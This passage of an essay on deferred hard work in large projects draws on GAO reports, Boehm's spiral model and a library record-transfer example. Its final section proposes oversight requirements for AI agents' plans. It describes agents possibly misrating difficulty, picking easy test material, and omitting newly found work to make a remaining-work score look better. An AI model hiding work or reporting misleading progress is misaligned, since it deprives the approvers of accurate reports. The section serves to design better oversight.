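TRW wrote the 2,000 pages too early. The prototype was an attempt at the hard part, and it would have been even more useful before anyone had written them. TRW should have delayed committing to a one-second response time, but started early on finding out what users needed. The library can likewise leave most of the tasks for its record transfer unwritten while somebody opens the files.

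Technology can also be worth waiting for. The companies that GAO studied first put the technologies that are most needed and most ready into a product, then add others to later versions as they mature.

### Comparing the saving with the surprise

A simple rule is to wait if the expected saving from waiting is larger than the expected cost of finding out late. Suppose that at the end of phase one, the library hears that a software company may release a converter for its old record formats. The team puts the chance at 50 percent and thinks the converter would save $30,000, so waiting saves $15,000 on average. It also sees a 30 percent chance that the records are in much worse condition than the plan assumes. If they are, finding out in phase four instead of now would add $80,000, mostly for extra staff and keeping the old system running. The average cost of finding out late is therefore $24,000,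 so the team should start now. It should wait only if the chance of bad records is below about 19 percent.

The team can also spend $3,000 on a trial transfer of a few hundred records in each format. If the trial shows that the records are bad, the team starts the whole transfer immediately. Otherwise, it waits for the converter.

| Choice | Average gain compared with starting now |
|---|---|
| Start the transfer now | $0 |
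| Wait | $15,000 − $24,000 = −$9,000 |
| Run the trial, then decide | 70% of $15,000 − $3,000 = $7,500 |

The trial is the best choice here, and it would be better than starting at once at any cost below $10,500. These figures assume that the trial always gives the right answer, which a real one wouldn't. Still, the most important hard work to do first is often only the part that shows how hard the rest will be.

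Boehm uses the same arithmetic, multiplying the probability of each loss by its size, to decide how long to test software before selling it. More testing reduces the expected loss from defects but increases the expected loss from competitors who get to market first. The best time to stop is when the sum of these expected losses is smallest, which is much sooner for an internet company than for a nuclear power plant. He warns that the calculation takes a fair amount of experience with how likely and how large such losses are.

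Few managers have that experience with a job nobody has done before, and a manager who wants to wait can always raise the estimated chance that the converter will appear. A reviewer can make this harder by keeping the estimates from each decision. If the library postponed the transfer because it estimated a 50 percent chance that the converter would appear within six months, and six months later it hasn't, the team needs a new reason to use 50 percent again.

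### Splitting risky packages and planning up to a test

GAO warns against detailing ill-defined work too soon, but it makes an exception for planning packages that carry significant risk or lie on or near the critical path, which planners should break into smaller activities. A three-month bar for the record transfer can hide postponed work, but if the schedule lists "read 100 records in each format" for next week, planners can tell by the following week whether anyone has done it.

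Planners can evade this rule by splitting the package without learning anything more about the work. "Transfer records, month one," "month two" and "month three" are smaller activities, but they contain no more information than the original package. Planners can also call the package low-risk, or shorten it until it is no longer near the critical path. The rule works best if the first smaller activity is an investigation, since that is usually the only part the team knows enough to plan.

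GAO's advice to plan each wave up to a review or test addresses a different gap. If a test is eight months away and a team plans only six months in detail, the last two months before the test will be a planning package, although the team's success depends on them. GAO's *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete* warns that waves based on calendar dates may leave too little detail for reasons like this. A team that plans up to the test has to decide now what must be ready by then.

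But the team can still choose an easy test or schedule the hard work just after it, as the Navy did when it scheduled work on some of the Ford's equipment for just after the ship's delivery. GAO presents both pieces of advice as good practice but gives no figures comparing programs that followed them with programs that didn't.

Boehm would make undemanding reviews stricter by having each one cover the whole project. At an early review, developers must show that at least one design is viable from a business perspective. By a later one, they must have eliminated every significant risk or have an acceptable plan for managing it. At both, they must argue that the proposed product would meet its requirements within the planned budget and schedule. The customer and users can stop a project that fails either review. A team can't pass by finishing only the easy half of the work, unless the reviewers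 accept a vague plan for the rest.

It also matters who attends the reviews. A project at the University of Southern California to build a viewer for its digital library chose a fast commercial program that ran well only on Windows. Many of the library's users had Mac or Unix machines, but the reviewers approved the program because versions for those machines seemed likely to be available soon. The versions were actually a long way off, and the team switched to a slower program after wasting a good deal of work. Boehm thinks a Mac or Unix user at the first review would have prompted someone to check on those versions.

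### Letting risk set the order

These reviews belong to a broader method called the spiral model. In most plans for building software, the order of work is fixed in advance, with requirements followed by design and then code. Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, proposed that developers choose each step according to the largest remaining risk. They work in cycles:

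1. They set out what they want from some part of the product, the different ways to build it, and the limits on cost and time.
2. They compare the options and look for uncertainties that could sink the project.
3. They reduce those uncertainties as cheaply as they can, for example with a prototype, a simulation or a survey of users.
4. They do whatever the remaining risks call for next, and then review the results and the plan for the following cycle with everyone concerned.

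If the main risk is that users will dislike the screens, the next step is probably another prototype. If the screens are settled and the main risk is that the parts won't fit together, the next step is a careful specification.

Risk also determines how much detail to work out. When TRW designed a tool for tracing software requirements, its engineers worked out the riskiest features completely, including how an "undo" command would behave. They did very little on the help messages, because a mistake there would be easy to fix. In a typical bow wave, teams do the easy work first and put off the risky work.

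Boehm recognized that uneven detail in a specification could also hide problems. Developers who were inexperienced or had bid too low might elaborate the parts they understood and skim over the rest. Unless experienced people reviewed the result, he wrote, the project would give "an illusion of progress" while heading for disaster. Requiring the same detail everywhere doesn't solve this, because the few experts then have to search for the critical problems in hundreds of pages of unimportant detail.

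A safeguard that takes less effort is Boehm's list of a project's ten biggest risks, each with a plan for resolving it. Managers review the list every month and compare the ranking with the previous month's. If "old loan records" has been first on the library's list since March and nobody has done anything about it, managers will see this even if the team has met every date. The list won't help if the team leaves the records off it, or writes what Boehm calls impeccable plans with no commitment to carry them out.

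The evidence for the spiral model comes mostly from people who used it and liked it. Boehm's main example is a set of programming tools that TRW built for its own staff. The first cycle took only two person-months and ruled out one popular option, a single shared computer for the whole company, because projects with different levels of secrecy couldn't use it. The next cycle took 12 person-months. Every project that fully used the finished tools was at least 50 percent more productive than a cost model predicted for traditional methods. But that figure measures the benefit of the tools, and a team that planned them in another way might have built equally good ones. The developers also identified but underestimated the risk that projects delivering software for other kinds of computer might not accept a Unix-based system. Many didn't, so fewer projects than expected used the tools.

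Early prototypes can mislead. The technology magazine Baseline describes how a project might win approval with an impressive prototype that has a fatal flaw. The library's team could win approval this way by demonstrating its transfer on the newest and cleanest records.

Contracts also make the spiral model harder to use. TRW could change direction freely on an internal project, but customers who pay an outside company usually want to know in advance what they will get. Boehm compared good funding to stud poker, where a player pays a little to see another card and can then fold. He thought the Pentagon, which commits early to funding whole programs, needed an alternative like this.

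### A second estimate of the remaining cost

An independent estimate guards against a budget that understates later work, because the estimator doesn't need the program to look affordable. In *Defense Acquisition Reform*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Oakley (2025) said that GAO's own analysis of the Navy's Columbia-class submarine put the likely cost overruns at more than six times the contractor's estimate and almost five times the Navy's.

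The Navy's figure was therefore much closer to the contractor's than to GAO's, although the Navy is the customer and would have to find the money. A second opinion may not help much if it comes from an organization that also wants the program to go ahead. We don't yet know how accurate GAO's figure is, because the submarines are still under construction, but the Navy has since said that delivery of the first one is planned for 12 months after the contract date.

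An estimate can be independent of the contractor and still depend on the contractor's data. GAO's standard methods include forecasts from earned value, and an outside analyst who relied on the cost performance index (CPI) would have missed the whole overrun in the program that did its easy work first. The analyst has to estimate the unfinished work directly, which takes longer and requires someone who understands that work.

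Managers can also ignore the estimate. In 2008 Senator Carl Levin proposed a new Pentagon director of independent cost assessment. Spring (2008) objected in *Congress Should Not Permit Negative GAO Report to Curtail Weapons Programs* that the department already had a group that probably did this job. If he was right, the problem may have been that too few people were willing to act on independent estimates. A new office would then help only if managers had to explain publicly why they had used a lower number.

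### Mature technology first

In July 2026, GAO recommended that the Pentagon change its rules so that programs meant to deliver quickly with several technologies either start only with those "considered mature" or develop the immature ones separately. This would stop a program from beginning its five-year period with its hardest problem still unsolved. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open, so there are no results yet.

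GAO measures technology maturity on a scale from 1 to 9 and generally requires a 7 before product development begins. From 2018 through 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the fast-track route with immature technologies, some of them at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programs now on the route, seven still have immature technologies. The B-52 bomber's new engines are due to provide an initial capability 14 years after the program entered the fast track. The F-15EX fighter entered with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, according to GAO.

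The contrast supports the recommendation, but the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so it might have gone well under almost any rule. A better comparison would match programs of similar ambition, some of which had matured their technology first, and count the time they spent on that work. Otherwise, a program could look faster because its hardest years came before its official start.

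Programs can get around a maturity rule by not naming the technologies it applies to. Since 2018, 11 programs have started on the fast track without identifying any critical technologies. One was the Army's XM30 combat vehicle. The Army identified the vehicle's critical technologies this year, seven years after putting it on the fast track, and rated several of them immature. The program also had more time than the five-year limit suggests, because the Pentagon counts the five years for older programs from the first commitment of money, which for the XM30 was in 2021.

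Developing a technology separately can move a bow wave instead of preventing one. If the vehicle program counts on a new sensor from a separate effort that nobody has funded, the vehicle's reports will show no problem until the vehicle needs the sensor. GAO says these programs currently have no other way to get technology ready for quick use. So the second half of the recommendation depends on the Pentagon paying for separate development, and on the main program not assuming that this development will succeed.

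### When the parts only work together

Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, thought that GAO's preference for settling things in order was already doing harm in 2008. GAO then wanted programs to show mature technology before starting development, a stable design midway through development, and a mature production process before starting production. None of the 72 programs GAO assessed had met all three requirements. Spring took this as a sign that the standard couldn't be used to tell good programs from bad ones.

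His best argument is about systems whose parts can only be tested together. As he read the rule, the Pentagon could never have built GPS, because it would have had to show that all the satellites worked as a network before buying the first one. He also pointed out that fielding missile interceptors, against GAO's advice, let the military test the system that directs them.

The GPS example overstates what GAO asks for, at least now. GAO's maturity standard applies to individual technologies, and it accepts level 6 for satellites because demonstrating them in space is difficult. A program can test a satellite's clock without launching the other satellites. But some failures appear only when many parts interact, and early deployment may be the cheapest way to find and fix those first. Missile defense managers could have defended some early fielding for this reason, provided they budgeted for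 the problems that tests might reveal.

Spring also objected to the cost of checking. In the early 1990s, the director of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization tracked what it took to support one decision on the THAAD missile defense program. The decision required 325,000 hours of government and contractor labor, more than a ton of documents and $22 million. From this, Spring estimated, without showing the calculation, that such requirements could cost the Pentagon $4 billion a year. If finding a problem late could cost the program $1 billion, the $22 million review would pay for itself by reducing the chance of that loss by 2.2 percentage points, which it could do only if it changed someone's mind.

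GAO has since also criticized strict sequence. Oakley told Congress that programs fix their requirements, costs and schedules before they have tested critical technologies, then spend years building to requirements that may be obsolete. She recommended short cycles in which developers build a basic version, test it with users, and decide what to add. The companies GAO takes as models review the case for each product at least every six months and drop technologies that aren't ready. Short cycles limit how long hard work can stay hidden, though GAO still wants each technology to work before it goes into a product.

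Leaving work out of the basic version also postpones it. The library could open its new catalogue with only current loans and keep the old system for looking up earlier ones. That would be usable, and the library could decide later whether the old records are worth transferring. But if staff need the old records to manage current loans, the basic version doesn't work and the transfer is simply late. A reviewer can ask whether users would accept the product if the next version never came.

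The Pentagon's experience shows how easily managers can adopt the vocabulary without the practice. Oakley said some fast-track programs plan five years of "rapid prototyping" followed by five or more years of further development. In 2026, only 16 of the 48 programs GAO examined reported having or planning a basic version that met all of GAO's criteria. GAO also says the GPS ground control system would have benefited from incorporating user feedback during development. By 2019 the program had a growing list of unaddressed issues because it hadn't done so. The Space Force canceled the program in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

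### What to require of an AI agent's plan

Someone who approves an AI agent's plan could adapt several of these remedies. The three requirements below are only proposals, since nobody seems to have published a test of whether they stop agents from deferring hard work.

Before starting, the agent would **list every part of the work it doesn't yet know how to do**, estimate the effort for each as a range, and say what would narrow the range. For the library, one entry might be "two undocumented record formats, 40 to 200 hours, narrower after reading 100 records of each." The agent would update the list as it worked, as Boehm's managers did with their risks. An approver who saw the same entry at the top of three successive reports would know to ask about it.

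The difficulty estimates are the weak point. In the puzzle-game experiment, models usually estimated that they could still finish within budget in runs that went on to fail, so an agent may mistakenly rate a very hard part as routine. It could also rate every part as moderately hard, which would satisfy the requirement but give the approver no useful information. A second model could estimate the difficulty without seeing the first one's figures, but two models with similar training may make the same mistake. Records of how often agents have failed at similar parts would be better evidence where they exist.

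The approver could let the agent spend up to a tenth of its budget on the hardest part before it does anything else. The agent would then report what worked, what failed and how its estimate had changed, even if it hadn't finished that part. The approver could let the job continue, wait for a better tool, or cancel the job while most of the budget remained.

The approver should choose the test material, for the same reason that developers shouldn't choose what their own demonstration leaves out. Suppose 5 percent of the library's old records are corrupt. If the library picks ten at random, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 40 percent, and with 100 it is over 99 percent. If the agent picks the records, it may choose clean ones without meaning to, perhaps because they are easier to open.

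An agent that has done nine easy parts out of ten can look nearly finished when the tenth is most of the work, as with task counts. Its report should therefore also show the hours of work left, which would serve the same purpose as a terminal cost.

A simple version of this score would reward agents for not reporting new work. Suppose an agent with 20 hours of work left does four hours and discovers six more. Its remaining work rises to 22 hours if it reports them, but falls to 16 if it doesn't. The approver should record the four hours done separately from the change in the estimate, and should not penalize an agent for work it reports when it finds it. The penalty should apply to work missing from the estimate that someone else finds later, which requires someone to check for such work.

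Researchers could test all three requirements on the ten-part job described earlier by running the same agent with and without each one. They would compare how soon it tried the hard part, how accurate its reports were, and how many jobs it finished for the same money. In some of the jobs, waiting should be the right choice, for example because a tool that makes the hard part easy becomes available halfway through. Otherwise, an agent that always started with the hardest part would get a perfect score for timing, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed the drawbacks of waiting or was just following an instruction.
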